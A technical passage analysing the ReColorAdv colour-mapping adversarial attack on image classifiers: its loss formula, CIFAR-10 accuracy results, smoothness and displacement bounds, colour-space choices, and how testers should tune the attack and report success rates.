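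If "lowest loss" in step 7 includes the smoothness penalty, the attack may return a smooth image that the classifier still gets right, even though another iteration produced a rougher image that fooled it. A robustness test should keep the best image among those that fool the classifier, and use the lowest-loss image only if none do.

### A sign error in the printed loss

The misclassification term should fall as the classifier gets closer to a mistake. Laidlaw and Feizi print it, in slightly different notation, as

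max( max over i ≠ y of (z_i − z_y), 0 )

Here z_i is the logit for class i and y is the true class. Minimising this loss would help the classifier. Suppose a picture of a cat gets logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for frog. The largest difference is 3 − 5 = −2, so the loss is already 0 and can't be reduced. If a colour change raised the dog logit to 4 and lowered the cat logit to 3, the loss would rise to 1, and minimising it would restore the correct label.

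The attack needs the difference the other way round, as in ACE:

max( z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i, 0 )

For the cat, this version starts at 2 and reaches 0 when the dog score equals the cat score. The mistake probably arose because Carlini and Wagner wrote the formula for targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong label. If y stands for that label, the printed version is correct.

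The NeurIPS version of Laidlaw and Feizi's paper has the same sign. Their experiments are very unlikely to have used it, because minimising the printed formula would have left correctly classified images unchanged, and accuracy fell to 3.0%. Implementing the attack from the paper therefore requires reversing the difference. Users of *ReColorAdv*, Laidlaw and Feizi's software package, can check the sign by recording the misclassification term for one correctly classified image during the attack. The term should start above zero and reach zero as the label changes.

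Even with the right sign, the loss cannot fall below zero. It reaches zero once the classifier makes a mistake, and from then on only the smoothness penalty provides a gradient. The penalty smooths out the colour changes until the correct class is about to score highest again. The search therefore tends to end near the decision boundary, where the wrong class scores only slightly higher than the correct one.

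Such images are good enough to measure the attacked network's accuracy, but they are likely to transfer poorly to other networks. ACE continues until the wrong class leads by a preset margin, and a transfer test with ReColorAdv should use the same stopping rule. Laidlaw and Feizi did not test transfer between networks.

### How close the mapping comes to additive noise

The CIELUV grid has 16 · 32 · 32 = 16,384 points and 49,152 adjustable numbers, 16 times as many as the 3,072 channel values in a CIFAR-10 image. Each pixel uses eight grid points, so an image's 1,024 pixels use at most 8,192 points, half of the grid, and the misclassification term has no effect on the rest.

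The attacker still has more than enough grid values to treat most pixels separately. Each cube has eight adjustable corners, so the attacker can usually map eight different colours within it to any eight new colours. Neighbouring cubes share corners, which somewhat limits this freedom, but the colours in a small photograph are often spread over many cubes. Without constraints on the grid values, the attack on such a photograph would be almost the same as an additive one.

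The displacement bound alone does not prevent this. Two neighbouring pixels on a smooth wall might have red values of 0.40 and 0.41 and the same green and blue values. They lie in the same cube of the RGB grid, 24% of its width apart. The corners on either side may move by 0.1 in opposite directions, a difference of 0.2, so the changes to the two pixels can differ by 0.24 · 0.2 = 0.048. The original red difference of 0.01 can therefore grow to 0.058 or reverse to −0.038. An additive attack with the usual limit of 8/255 can change the same red difference by at most 0.063.

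Without a smoothness penalty, ReColorAdv would have nearly as much control over fine texture as a typical additive attack, and it could also shift whole areas of colour about three times as far. The penalty keeps the change a recolouring rather than a noise pattern, so a published result is hard to interpret unless it states the penalty's weight.

The attacker has less freedom per pixel in larger images. A 224 × 224 photograph has 150,528 channel values, about three times as many as the grid has numbers, and many of its pixels fall in the same cubes of the grid. Using one function for all pixels therefore restricts the attacker much less on the small images of CIFAR-10, which Laidlaw and Feizi used for all their accuracy measurements.

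### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

Laidlaw and Feizi attacked ResNet-32, a 32-layer convolutional network. They also produced versions trained against particular attacks by training the ordinary network for 50 more passes through the data, with each batch half original images and half attacked ones. TRADES, a separate training method, balances accuracy on original images against stability under additive changes. The additive attack in the table can change each channel value by up to 8/255.

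| Network | Original images | ReColorAdv, CIELUV | ReColorAdv, RGB | Additive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.2% | 3.0% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| Trained on ReColorAdv | 88.7% | 45.8% | 43.5% | 5.7% |
| Trained on additive attack | 84.8% | 50.6% | 74.9% | 30.6% |
| TRADES | 84.4% | 59.2% | 81.3% | 53.6% |
| Undefended, greyscale | 88.3% | 4.1% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Trained on ReColorAdv, greyscale | 85.8% | 38.9% | 40.8% | 4.2% |

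ReColorAdv reduces the undefended network's accuracy to almost zero, although it changes colours much less than a hue shift does. Training on ReColorAdv raises accuracy under attack to 45.8% but lowers accuracy on original images by 3.5 points. Surprisingly, training on additive attacks works better still, raising accuracy under ReColorAdv to 50.6%. Against the RGB version of ReColorAdv, that network's accuracy is only ten points lower than on original images.

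Additive training was nearly useless against the HSV-shift attack and colour curves. Laidlaw and Feizi say it carries over to ReColorAdv because ReColorAdv and additive attacks both change pixels in place rather than moving them. But a hue shift also changes pixels in place, so this can't be the whole explanation. The size of the changes must matter, because ReColorAdv changes colours by a limited amount while a hue shift can turn red into cyan. ReColorAdv's near-additive control over fine texture may also contribute, in which case additive training would protect the network against the part of ReColorAdv that most resembles noise. Repeating the test with a much heavier smoothness penalty would help separate these two explanations.

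The sample images that Laidlaw and Feizi show for TRADES come from a WideResNet, a larger kind of network than ResNet-32. If the accuracy figures for TRADES come from the same network, some of its advantage may be due to the network's size.

The defended networks would probably lose more accuracy in a longer search. Going from 100 to 300 steps lowers the accuracy of the network trained on ReColorAdv from 50.2% to 45.8%, and that of TRADES from 64.8% to 59.2%. Laidlaw and Feizi do not report longer runs, so these results do not show where the decline would stop. Small differences between their figures mean little, because accuracy on original images differs by up to half a point between the two sets of results, even though it does not depend on the number of attack steps.

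#### What the third dimension adds

Laidlaw and Feizi also tried a version with three separate functions, one per channel, so that the new red value, for example, depends only on the old red value. This imposes the same restriction as colour curves, except that the functions may slope downwards. In RGB, the undefended network's accuracy on the test images was 9.3% with separate functions and 8.2% with the full mapping. In CIELUV, it was 8.4% with separate functions and 4.4% with the full mapping. The figures for the full mapping match those from the 100-step runs, so the comparison probably used 100 steps throughout.

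If each channel's function also has 25 points, the restricted RGB attack needs only 75 numbers instead of 46,875. On this network, the full mapping's additional numbers reduce accuracy by about one more percentage point. Nearly any well-optimised colour attack reduces an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to below 10%, so there is little room for attacks to differ. A comparison on an adversarially trained network would better show what the full mapping adds, but Laidlaw and Feizi report this comparison only for an undefended network.

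A tester who has both versions should run them on the same defended network with the same bounds. If the accuracies are close, the separate functions are better for diagnosis, because three curves are much easier to read than a table of 15,625 colours. If the full mapping lowers accuracy much more, the network's errors depend on particular combinations of red, green and blue, and testing with curves alone would have missed them.

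### Greyscale networks

Removing colour does not stop ReColorAdv. Laidlaw and Feizi trained a network that converts every image to greyscale before classifying it, and the attack reduced its accuracy from 88.3% to 4.1%, almost as low as for the undefended colour network. The conversion is part of the model, so the attack's gradient can pass through it. The greyscale network trained on ReColorAdv had an accuracy of 38.9%, compared with 45.8% for the colour network trained the same way.

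Changes in lightness are therefore enough to fool a network, even when limited, as in the CIELUV version, to 6 units on a scale of 100. Zhao and colleagues found greyscale conversion more helpful against colour attacks, but they tested it as a step added before the classifier. Laidlaw and Feizi's experiment is the better test of greyscale as a defence because its attack takes the conversion into account.

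The greyscale network also doesn't reduce the attack to a tone curve. The yellowish green (0.4, 0.6, 0.2) and the pink (0.80, 0.45, 0.50) both have a luma of 0.53, so conversion by luma gives them the same grey. ReColorAdv changes the colours before the conversion. In RGB it may add 0.1 to every channel of the green and subtract 0.1 from every channel of the pink, which gives greys of 0.63 and 0.43. The grey picture then has a new edge where the two colours meet. A tone curve applied to the grey picture could not create that edge, because it maps equal greys to equal greys.

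The result therefore does not show how much damage a pure tone curve within the same limit would do. A tester can measure this by converting the images to greyscale before applying ReColorAdv with equal changes in all three channels. The difference between the accuracy under this attack and under the original one would show how much the attacker gains from knowing colours that the classifier never receives.

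### Photographs of ordinary size

Laidlaw and Feizi show attacked ImageNet photographs that fool Inception-v4, a large convolutional network, next to the originals and magnified pictures of the differences. They give no accuracy figures for ImageNet, so these examples show that the attack can succeed on larger photographs, but not how often it does.

The missing figure is fairly easy to obtain, because Laidlaw and Feizi supply a script that downloads a trained ResNet-50 and runs the attack on ImageNet images. The settings matter as much as the resulting accuracy, because later work has not always used 300 steps. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020), which proposes a defence against many kinds of imperceptible change, uses ReColorAdv as one of its test attacks. The commands Laidlaw published in *perceptual-advex* use 100 steps for CIFAR-10 and 200 steps with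 a bound of 0.06 for ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes. Accuracy is likely to be several points higher with 100 steps than with 300, so results from the two papers are not directly comparable even on the same network.

### Adding small changes to each pixel

Laidlaw and Feizi prove their theorem about combining recolouring with additive changes for the simplest colour rule, a single brightness gain on a grey image.

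Suppose all pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and 0 < ε1 < ε2. An additive attacker may change each pixel by up to ε1. A second attacker may multiply all pixels by a single gain c between 1 − ε2 and 1 + ε2. A third may apply such a gain and then change each pixel by up to ε1. If the image has at least two pixels and at least one is brighter than ε1/ε2, the third attacker can produce an image that neither of the others can.

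In a two-pixel image (0.5, 0.8) with ε1 = 0.03 and ε2 = 0.1, the second pixel is brighter than ε1/ε2 = 0.3, so the condition holds. The third attacker multiplies both pixels by 0.9, which gives (0.45, 0.72), and then adds 0.03 to the first, which gives (0.48, 0.72). The additive attacker can't produce this image because the second pixel has changed by 0.08, which is more than ε1. The attacker with the gain can't produce it either, because it must apply the same gain to both pixels, and this image requires 0.96 for the first and 0.9 for the second.

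The general proof follows the same steps. If x2 is the bright pixel and x1 is any other pixel, we multiply every pixel by 1 − ε2, then add ε1 to x1 alone.

- The new image is out of reach for the additive attacker. The second pixel has moved by ε2 · x2, which is more than ε1 because x2 is greater than ε1/ε2.
- It is also out of reach for the attacker with the gain. The second pixel requires c · x2 = (1 − ε2) · x2, so c must be 1 − ε2. The first pixel would then have to be (1 − ε2) · x1, but it is ε1 larger than that.

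The third attacker can also do everything the other two can, by setting the gain to 1 or the additive changes to 0, so it can produce strictly more images than either of them.

Laidlaw and Feizi state the theorem more broadly, for any set of starting images that contains a bright enough one. The proof doesn't support this, because it only shows that the new image, (0.48, 0.72), is out of reach from one particular starting image. If the set also contains the new image, the other two attackers can reach it by changing nothing. If the set contains every possible grey image, the combination adds nothing. The theorem holds for a single starting image, which is the case that matters when a tester attacks one picture at a time.

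The theorem also does not involve classifiers. A larger set of reachable images may contain no additional misclassified images, so experiments are needed to determine whether the combination is a stronger attack.

#### Combined attacks in practice

Laidlaw and Feizi combined ReColorAdv with the additive attack and with StAdv, a spatial attack by Xiao and colleagues that moves pixels slightly along a smooth flow. They applied the attacks in sequence and optimised all the parameters together. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with ReColorAdv in CIELUV.

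| Network | ReColorAdv | Additive | ReColorAdv and additive | Spatial and additive | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on additive attack | 50.6% | 30.6% | 8.9% | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| TRADES | 59.2% | 53.6% | 22.0% | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| Trained on ReColorAdv and additive | 19.5% | 7.5% | 5.2% | 4.1% | 4.6% |
| Trained on all three | 17.2% | 7.3% | 5.5% | 3.7% | 3.6% |

On the network trained against additive attacks, adding ReColorAdv lowers accuracy from 30.6% to 8.9%. Trying each attack separately on every image would probably be less effective, since about 18% of images would still be classified correctly if the two attacks succeeded independently. The combined attack leaves only half that share, which suggests that the two kinds of change work together on the same image. For TRADES, the same calculation gives 38%, compared with the measured 22.0%.

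Colour contributes much less once spatial changes are available. The spatial and additive attacks together already reduce the accuracy of the well-defended TRADES network to 8.6%, and adding ReColorAdv lowers it by only another 2.9 points, to 5.7%.

The network trained on ReColorAdv combined with additive changes keeps only 5.2% accuracy under that combined attack, less than the network trained on additive changes alone. Laidlaw and Feizi suggest that the 100 steps used in training were too few, because combined attacks have more parameters and so need more steps. Consistent with this, the same network appears to keep 14.9% accuracy in a 100-step test. It had learned to resist a weak version of the attack, so testing it only with the training settings would have overstated its robustness.

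The joint search also misses successful attacks during testing. Against the network trained on ReColorAdv and additive changes, the spatial attack alone leaves 2.7% accuracy, while all three attacks together leave 4.6%. The combination includes the spatial attack as a special case, so a perfect search could not do worse. Hsiung and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they tuned four colour parameters and rotation jointly. A tester should therefore run each attack alone as well as in combination, and count an image as correctly classified only if the network gets it right in every run.

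The combined images are hardly further from the originals, as measured by LPIPS, than those from a single attack, and some are closer. This is plausible because the loss stops at the first mistake, and each kind of change can be smaller when they are combined. A combined attack may therefore alter colour very little on some images. A tester can check how much of a result is due to colour by removing the additive and spatial changes from the successful images and classifying them again.

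## Setting bounds and smoothness

An unconstrained colour mapping can do almost anything to a small picture, so a ReColorAdv result means little unless the limits on the mapping are stated. Laidlaw and Feizi use four controls, each of which prevents a different visible fault: a displacement bound (which can differ between coordinates), a smoothness penalty, the resolution of the grid and the choice of colour space.

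### How far a colour may move

The displacement bound is the largest change allowed to a colour along each coordinate. It prevents wholesale recolouring, such as a green sky. Laidlaw and Feizi set it to 0.1 for each RGB channel, which is about 25 steps on the 0 to 255 scale and three times the usual additive limit, and to 0.06 for each scaled coordinate in CIELUV. They allow larger changes than an additive attack does because people notice a uniform change less than separate changes to each pixel.

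The HSV-shift attack has no such bound. A half-turn of hue changes the yellowish green to violet, lowering its green by 0.4 and raising its blue by 0.4, four times what ReColorAdv allows in RGB. The same half-turn changes pure red to cyan, which changes all three channels by 1. Even with changes this large, similar vivid colours still end up similar, so a test has to limit both how far colours move and how unevenly they move.

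A tester can cap the hue shift to compare the two attacks at similar strength. Channels change with hue at a rate of 6 · V · S per full turn, so keeping each channel of a fully vivid colour within 0.1 of its original value limits the hue shift to a sixtieth of the wheel, or 6 degrees. For the yellowish green, the limit is 15 degrees.

### How a bounded function can reverse light and dark

The bound limits how far each colour moves, but it doesn't stop two similar colours from moving in opposite directions. The lightness axis of the CIELUV grid has 16 points, spaced 1/15 apart, and two neighbours lie at 0.400 and 0.467. With a bound of 0.06, the attack may raise the first to 0.460 and lower the second to 0.407. The darker tone is now the lighter one, although both changes are within the bound. On a wall with gradual shading, this leaves a visible band.

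Interpolation spreads this reversal to every tone between the two grid points. The slope between them is (0.407 − 0.460) / 0.067 = −0.8, and as with a colour curve, a negative slope swaps light and dark. With R grid points along an axis, a bound of ε alone allows any slope between 1 − 2ε(R − 1) and 1 + 2ε(R − 1).

| Axis | Grid points | Spacing | Bound | Slopes the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
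| CIELUV lightness | 16 | 0.067 | 0.06 | −0.8 to 2.8 |
| CIELUV u or v | 32 | 0.032 | 0.06 | −2.7 to 4.7 |
| Each RGB channel | 25 | 0.042 | 0.1 | −3.8 to 5.8 |

The RGB settings therefore allow the attack to multiply fine contrast by almost six, or to reverse it and multiply it by almost four. The bound alone prevents reversal only when 2ε is no larger than the spacing between points. This limits the grid to nine points along the lightness axis at ε = 0.06, and to six per channel in RGB at ε = 0.1. With six, the attack could still merge neighbouring tones completely.

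### The smoothness penalty

Laidlaw and Feizi discourage such jagged functions by comparing the changes at neighbouring grid points:

Σ ‖(f(g) − g) − (f(g') − g')‖

The sum runs over every grid point g and each of its neighbours g', and the double bars denote straight-line length. For the swapped pair, the changes are (+0.06, 0, 0) and (−0.06, 0, 0), so the length of their difference is 0.12. If both tones had risen by 0.06, the pair would have added nothing to the sum. The sum counts every pair twice, once from each point, so this pair adds 0.24. The published weight λ = 0.05 reduces that to 0.012 in the attack's total loss.

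Their paper first states smoothness as a constraint that no two neighbouring changes may differ by more than a fixed amount, ε_smooth. The attack can enforce the displacement bound by clipping each change, but they found the smoothness constraint difficult to enforce directly. They therefore replaced it with the penalty, which discourages jagged functions but still allows them. Their list of settings gives the weight λ but no value for ε_smooth.

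The penalty is small when few colours are involved. Suppose the two grid points swap while all their other neighbours stay where they are. If each point has six neighbours, one on either side along each axis, the weighted penalty is 0.072. The true class's logit often leads by several units, and an attack that overcomes a lead of 2 could include 27 such swaps before the penalty outweighed the gain. Swapping the same two lightness levels for all 1,024 combinations of u and v would bring a penalty of about 25, which is usually far more than the attack would gain. The penalty therefore works well against a reversal that affects every hue but poorly against one confined to a few shades. Banding is easiest to see in a clear sky, which consists of just a few shades.

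The form of the penalty has two further weaknesses. First, the penalty is 0.12 whether the two tones cross or move apart, to 0.340 and 0.527, though only crossing reverses the shading. Second, a 0.12 change in displacement gives a penalty of 0.12 whether it happens abruptly in one step or gradually in four steps of 0.03. Squaring the lengths would make the penalty lower for the gradual change, at 0.0036 rather than 0.0144.

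#### What photo enhancement adds

Programs that improve photographs use the same kind of colour table, and their designers have faced the same faults. In *Learning Image-adaptive 3D Lookup Tables for High Performance Photo Enhancement in Real-time*, Zeng, Cai and colleagues (2020) trained tables to imitate a professional retoucher. Without any control on smoothness, the tables were very irregular and produced bands in a photograph of the sky. A smoothness term alone left them irregular. A monotonicity term penalises a table wherever a higher input gives a lower output. Used alone, it removed much of the banding but left some rough patches, and the two terms together worked best.

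*LoopLUT* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adds a monotonicity term because smoothness alone does not suppress local reversals of light and dark, which are the main cause of banding.

For one pair of neighbours, such a term is max(0, output of the darker − output of the lighter). It equals 0.460 − 0.407 = 0.053 for the swapped pair and zero for the pair that moved apart. A tester can add this term to ReColorAdv along the lightness axis. It compares only colours with the same u and v, so a blue and a yellow of similar lightness could still change order.

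The smoothness weight needs more careful setting than the monotonicity weight. Zeng and colleagues tried smoothness weights from 0 to 0.1 and found that image quality fell above 0.0001, while the monotonicity weight made little difference. *4D LUT* (2022), on a related enhancement method, also reports that too much smoothing loses detail in the colour transformation and that the exact size of a larger monotonicity weight hardly matters. These smoothness weights don't carry over to ReColorAdv, because the penalties differ. Zeng and colleagues penalise squared differences between output colours, so a very heavy penalty pushes the table towards giving every input the same output colour. ReColorAdv penalises differences between the changes made to colours, so a very heavy penalty pushes it towards adding the same shift to every colour.

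### Why a Lipschitz condition is not enough

A Lipschitz condition is the standard mathematical way to forbid sudden jumps. It requires, for every pair of colours x and x',

‖f(x) − f(x')‖ ≤ κ · ‖x − x'‖

With κ = 1.5, two colours can end up at most 1.5 times as far apart as they started. Laidlaw and Feizi considered this condition and rejected it because constant functions satisfy it for any κ. For example, a function that turns the whole picture one shade of grey reduces the distance between any two colours to 0.

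A Lipschitz condition prevents similar colours from moving far apart, but it doesn't stop them from merging or changing order. For example, the photographic negative, f(x) = 1 − x, reverses the order of colours but preserves all distances between them, so it satisfies the condition with κ = 1. The tester cannot exclude it by choosing a smaller κ, because leaving the image unchanged also requires κ = 1.

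A displacement bound removes the extreme cases but leaves smaller ones. Within a bound of 0.1, a function can still set every red value from 0.4 to 0.6 equal to 0.5, which erases 51 levels of shading in an 8-bit image.

Comparing changes instead of colours solves this. A constant function changes two neighbouring grid colours by amounts that differ by exactly the distance between them, and a reversal makes the difference larger. If ε_smooth is smaller than the grid spacing h, the constraint therefore excludes both along that axis. It keeps the slope between 1 − ε_smooth/h and 1 + ε_smooth/h, which is between 0.55 and 1.45 on the lightness axis when ε_smooth = 0.03.

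A tester who needs this guarantee can enforce it crudely by rescaling the changes after each step. If the largest difference between neighbouring changes exceeds ε_smooth, the program multiplies every change by ε_smooth divided by that difference. The rescaled changes satisfy the constraint and stay within the displacement bound. This weakens the attack, because one rough spot in the grid shrinks every change, so it is sensible to keep the penalty as well.

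### Grid resolution

Laidlaw and Feizi use 32 points for each of u and v but only 16 for lightness. With more lightness points, the attack sometimes mapped light and dark shades of the same hue to very different colours. In their example, the light parts of a white car might turn green and the dark parts purple. This can satisfy the displacement bound for every pixel, but it looks wrong because people expect a car's paint to be one colour.

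A coarser lightness grid makes this harder. With 16 points, each cell covers about 6.7 units of lightness, compared with 3.2 for 32 points, and all the shades in a cell depend on the same eight corners. But sunlit paint with a lightness of 90 and shaded paint with a lightness of 60 are more than four cells apart on the 16-point axis, so the attack can still move them in different directions. The unsquared penalty does little to prevent this, since an abrupt transition from green to purple adds no more to it than a gradual one.

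Changing the resolution also changes the effect of λ. Doubling the number of steps along all three axes gives about eight times as many pairs of neighbours, each with about half the difference. The penalty for the same smooth function is then about four times as large, so λ should be divided by four. Otherwise, a finer grid may appear to weaken the attack when only the penalty has grown. An implementation that averages over the grid instead of summing needs a different λ.

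Exporting the learned function to a photo-editing table can also shift the colours slightly, because the function has to be resampled. These tables usually have 33 points per channel, according to Zeng and colleagues, and most of them don't coincide with the 25 points of ReColorAdv's RGB grid. When Ye and colleagues merged several tables into one, the interpolation error reached 9.5 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, enough to cause visible bands in the sky. Anyone who inspects or prints attacked images should produce them with the original grid.

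### Choosing a colour space

Laidlaw and Feizi ran ReColorAdv for 100 steps on the undefended CIFAR-10 network in four colour spaces. One was YPbPr, a video format that stores brightness and two colour differences. Another was HSV, for which they used their smoother approximation. The network's accuracy on the original images was 92.3%.

| Colour space and version | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
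| HSV, approximate | 2.1% |
| YPbPr | 2.6% |
| CIELUV | 4.4% |
| CIELUV, separate function for each coordinate | 8.4% |
| RGB | 8.2% |
| RGB, separate limit for each channel | 8.4% |
| RGB, separate function for each channel | 9.3% |

A displacement bound is in the units of its own colour space, so the same number can permit very different changes in different spaces. This complicates the result that approximate HSV gives the strongest attack. In HSV, a hue change of 0.1 turns pure red into orange, (1, 0.6, 0), which raises green by 0.6, but it leaves grey unchanged. In the version of YPbPr for standard-definition video, blue equals Y + 1.77 · Pb, so a bound of 0.1 on each coordinate lets blue change by 0.28, almost three times as much as the same bound allows in RGB.

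Even within RGB, numerically equal changes can look unequal. Raising all three channels of a mid-grey from 0.5 to 0.6 moves it by about 10 units in CIELUV and only makes it lighter. Changing it to (0.4, 0.6, 0.4) also alters each channel by 0.1, but moves it by about 41 units and makes it clearly green. This helps to explain the bright green blotches in the picture that Laidlaw and Feizi attacked in RGB. The same picture looked more realistic when attacked in CIELUV, because a limit on u and v directly restricts such tints.

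Additive attacks have the same difficulty. *Adversarial Image Generation by Spatial Transformation in Perceptual Colorspaces* (2023) notes that a small Lp distance doesn't always mean a small visible change. CIELUV reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. According to the reference page *Luv*, neither CIELUV nor the related Lab is truly perceptually uniform.

The comparison therefore does not show which colour space exposes the most weaknesses for a given amount of visible change. A fairer test would set the bound in each space so that the attacked images were, on average, equally far from the originals by a measure independent of all four spaces, and then compare accuracy. Until someone runs such a test, the reason to prefer CIELUV is that its limits are easier to interpret.

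Letting the coordinates influence one another helps the attack more in CIELUV than in RGB. Separate functions of u and v can make colours more or less vivid, but rotating all hues by the same angle requires mixing u and v. *SepLUT* (2022), a photo-enhancement paper, likewise applies a joint lookup table after separate channel curves so that it can alter hue and saturation.

### Separate limits for each coordinate

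The published CIELUV limits need checking before reuse. Laidlaw and Feizi write that a bound of 0.06 allows a change of 6 units in L and 3 units in u and v. But they divide u and v by 200, so 0.06 equals 12 units in those channels, and a limit of 3 units would require a bound of 0.015. Wolfram's documentation gives u and v a range of roughly −100 to 100, which agrees with a width of 200.

The two limits produce visibly different colours. A mid-grey with a lightness of 50 has RGB values of about 0.47. Raising u and v by 3 gives (0.48, 0.46, 0.45), a faintly warm grey. Raising them by 12 gives (0.52, 0.45, 0.40), which is recognisably brown.

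The error also reverses the purpose of the limits, which Laidlaw and Feizi say allow smaller changes in u and v because people usually notice changes in lightness less than changes in colour. With 0.06 everywhere, the attack may change u and v by twice as many units as L. A colour that reaches all three limits then moves √(6² + 12² + 12²) = 18 units, compared with about 7 under the limits they describe. They also say that the RGB and CIELUV settings allow similar total amounts of change, which fits 18 units better. The published accuracies therefore probably come from the 12-unit limit on u and v. A tester should run both (0.06, 0.06, 0.06) and (0.06, 0.015, 0.015) and report the limits in units of L, u and v.

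Stating the units also avoids confusion between programs that use different scales. *Luv* uses −215 to 215 as the reference range for u and v. If a programmer scaled the coordinates to that range, a bound of 0.06 would allow a change of almost 26 units. According to its documentation, Kornia's scale matches the floating-point version of CIELUV in OpenCV, another image library, but not OpenCV's 8-bit version.

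Researchers disagree about whether lightness or colour needs the tighter limit. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021) assume, contrary to Laidlaw and Feizi, that people are more sensitive to distortions of brightness than of colour. They point out that image and video compression relies on this and discards more colour information than brightness information. Both claims could be true, but of different changes. Compression removes fine detail, which the eye sees mainly in brightness. A change in lightness across the whole picture resembles a different exposure, while a uniform tint can make familiar objects look wrong. If so, a smooth mapping needs a tight limit on u and v, while a rough one needs closer control of lightness.

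A NeurIPS reviewer of the Laidlaw and Feizi paper asked for a different limit on each RGB channel too, because people are more sensitive to changes in green than in blue. Under the luma weights for high-definition television, changing green by 0.1 alters luma by 0.072, while the same change in blue alters it by only 0.007. In the comparison of colour spaces, separate RGB limits barely changed accuracy, which was 8.4% instead of 8.2%. Separate limits could still make the pictures look better, which accuracy doesn't measure.

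### What LPIPS can tell a tester

LPIPS measures the distance between the internal features that a trained network computes for two images, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. Laidlaw and Feizi used a version based on AlexNet. They varied the bounds of ReColorAdv and of the additive attack, separately and together, and plotted LPIPS against the share of images misclassified. For a given misclassification rate, a combination of the two attacks had the lowest LPIPS.

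That plot of error rate against LPIPS distance is a better guide to choosing bounds than either quantity alone. If raising the colour bound from 0.06 to 0.09 adds few errors but much distance, the larger bound mostly distorts the image. The result also means that the least visible attack, as measured by LPIPS, includes an additive part. Someone testing colour robustness specifically should still keep that part at zero, even though this gives a higher LPIPS at the same error rate.

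LPIPS is a weak guide to colour faults in particular. Ye and colleagues compared ten enhancement methods by LPIPS and by CIEDE2000, a formula for the perceived difference between two colours. On photographs with mixed exposure, DnLUT had the worst LPIPS (0.300) and an average colour error of 8.68, while LightenDiffusion had the second-best LPIPS (0.133) but a larger colour error of 9.33. These scores compare enhanced photographs with retouched targets, not attacked images with originals, but they show that the two measures can differ on which image is closer, so a tester should report both.

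LPIPS also averages over the whole picture, so a narrow band across the sky may barely affect the score. The score comes from a network trained to classify images, and that network may react to some changes that fool classifiers even when people hardly see them. Scores also depend on which network is used, so those based on AlexNet aren't comparable with those based on VGG. Aydin and colleagues used LPIPS and a second learned measure, but also asked people to compare the images because no such measure matches human vision precisely.

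### A tuning procedure

The order of the steps matters because a weak search or an error in the colour conversion can be mistaken for the effect of a bound. The tester should tune on images that the final test doesn't use.

1. Fix the colour space and its scale. In CIELUV, check that neutral greys have u and v close to 0, and write the limits in units as well as in scaled numbers.
2. Fix the search. Laidlaw and Feizi found that raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.01 lowered the TRADES network's accuracy under a combined colour, spatial and additive attack from 10.1% to 6.0%. Too slow a search makes any bound look safer than it is.
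3. Set all the bounds to 0. Accuracy should equal the accuracy on original images. If it doesn't, the conversion to CIELUV and back is changing the pictures.
4. Sweep the displacement bound with the grid and λ fixed. In CIELUV, lightness limits of 1.5, 3, 6 and 12 units are a reasonable start, once with equal limits on u and v and once with half as much.
5. At one or two of these bounds, sweep λ through 0, 0.005, 0.05, 0.5 and 5. With λ = 0, the result shows what the attack gains from jagged functions. At the highest weight, the function should be close to a single shift of all colours. If accuracy is still low, the network fails on plain tints and the rest of the grid adds little.
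6. Try 9, 16 and 32 lightness points, adjusting λ for the size of the grid. At a lightness limit of 6 units, the nine-point grid can't reverse light and dark between colours with equal u and v, so any accuracy it restores shows how much the attack depended on reversal or on other fine adjustments.

For every setting, the program should record the largest difference between neighbouring changes and the share of successful images that use a reversed part of the grid. For the second figure, it checks only the cells that contain colours from the image. The tester can use both figures to find faults that an average distance would miss and to decide which images to open.

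The visual check is quicker with a small set of photographs in which flaws are easy to see. The set should include a clear sky, a white car or wall in partial shade, a grey object and a finely textured surface.

| Visible fault | Where to look | What to change first |
|---|---|---|
| Tint over the whole picture | Grey and white objects | Lower the limits on u and v |
| Bright green or purple blotches | Pale, nearly grey surfaces | Move from RGB to CIELUV, or lower the limits on u and v |
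| Bands in a gradual transition | Sky, plain walls | Add a monotonicity term |
| Light and shaded paint in different colours | White cars and buildings | Use fewer lightness points |
| Speckle or exaggerated grain | Fine texture, noisy shadows | Raise λ |
| Shading that disappears | Rounded objects, clouds | Enforce ε_smooth below the grid spacing |

Tightening any of these controls usually raises accuracy under attack, so the tester should choose the limits by looking at the images and then use the same limits for every classifier compared.

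## Measuring how much accuracy is lost

After setting the limits on an attack, a tester has to summarise the results on thousands of attacked images in one number. Researchers use several measures, often under the same name, so two results that nearly agree can look far apart.

### Three meanings of "success rate"

Accuracy under attack is the share of all test images that the classifier gets right before the attack and still gets right afterwards. A published success rate can be any of the following:

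- the share of initially correct images that the classifier gets wrong after the attack
- the share of all images that it gets wrong after the attack, including those it got wrong from the start
- the share of all images whose predicted label changes, whether or not the old label was right

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) attack only images that the classifier initially gets right. In *Natural Color Fool*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) count every wrong answer as a success, so even unmodified images have a success rate of 7.5% against ResNet-50. Shamsabadi and colleagues count how often the attack changes the classifier's label.

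If a is the accuracy on original images and r the accuracy under attack, then:

- success on initially correct images = (a − r) / a
- error rate under attack = 1 − r

Hosseini and Poovendran's HSV-shift attack lowered VGG16's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%. Its success rate on initially correct images was therefore 87.9/93.6, or 93.9%, and the network's error rate under attack was 94.3%. The two rates are close because the network made few errors before the attack. If accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, the success rate would be 50% and the error rate 70%.

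The choice of measure can change which network looks more robust. In the ImageNet tests of Hsiung and colleagues, the hue attack lowered the standard network's accuracy by 25.2 percentage points (76.1% to 50.9%) and the additively trained network's by 24.3 points (62.4% to 38.1%). The additively trained network lost slightly fewer points, but the attack fooled it on 38.9% of the images it had first classified correctly, compared with 33.1% for the standard network.

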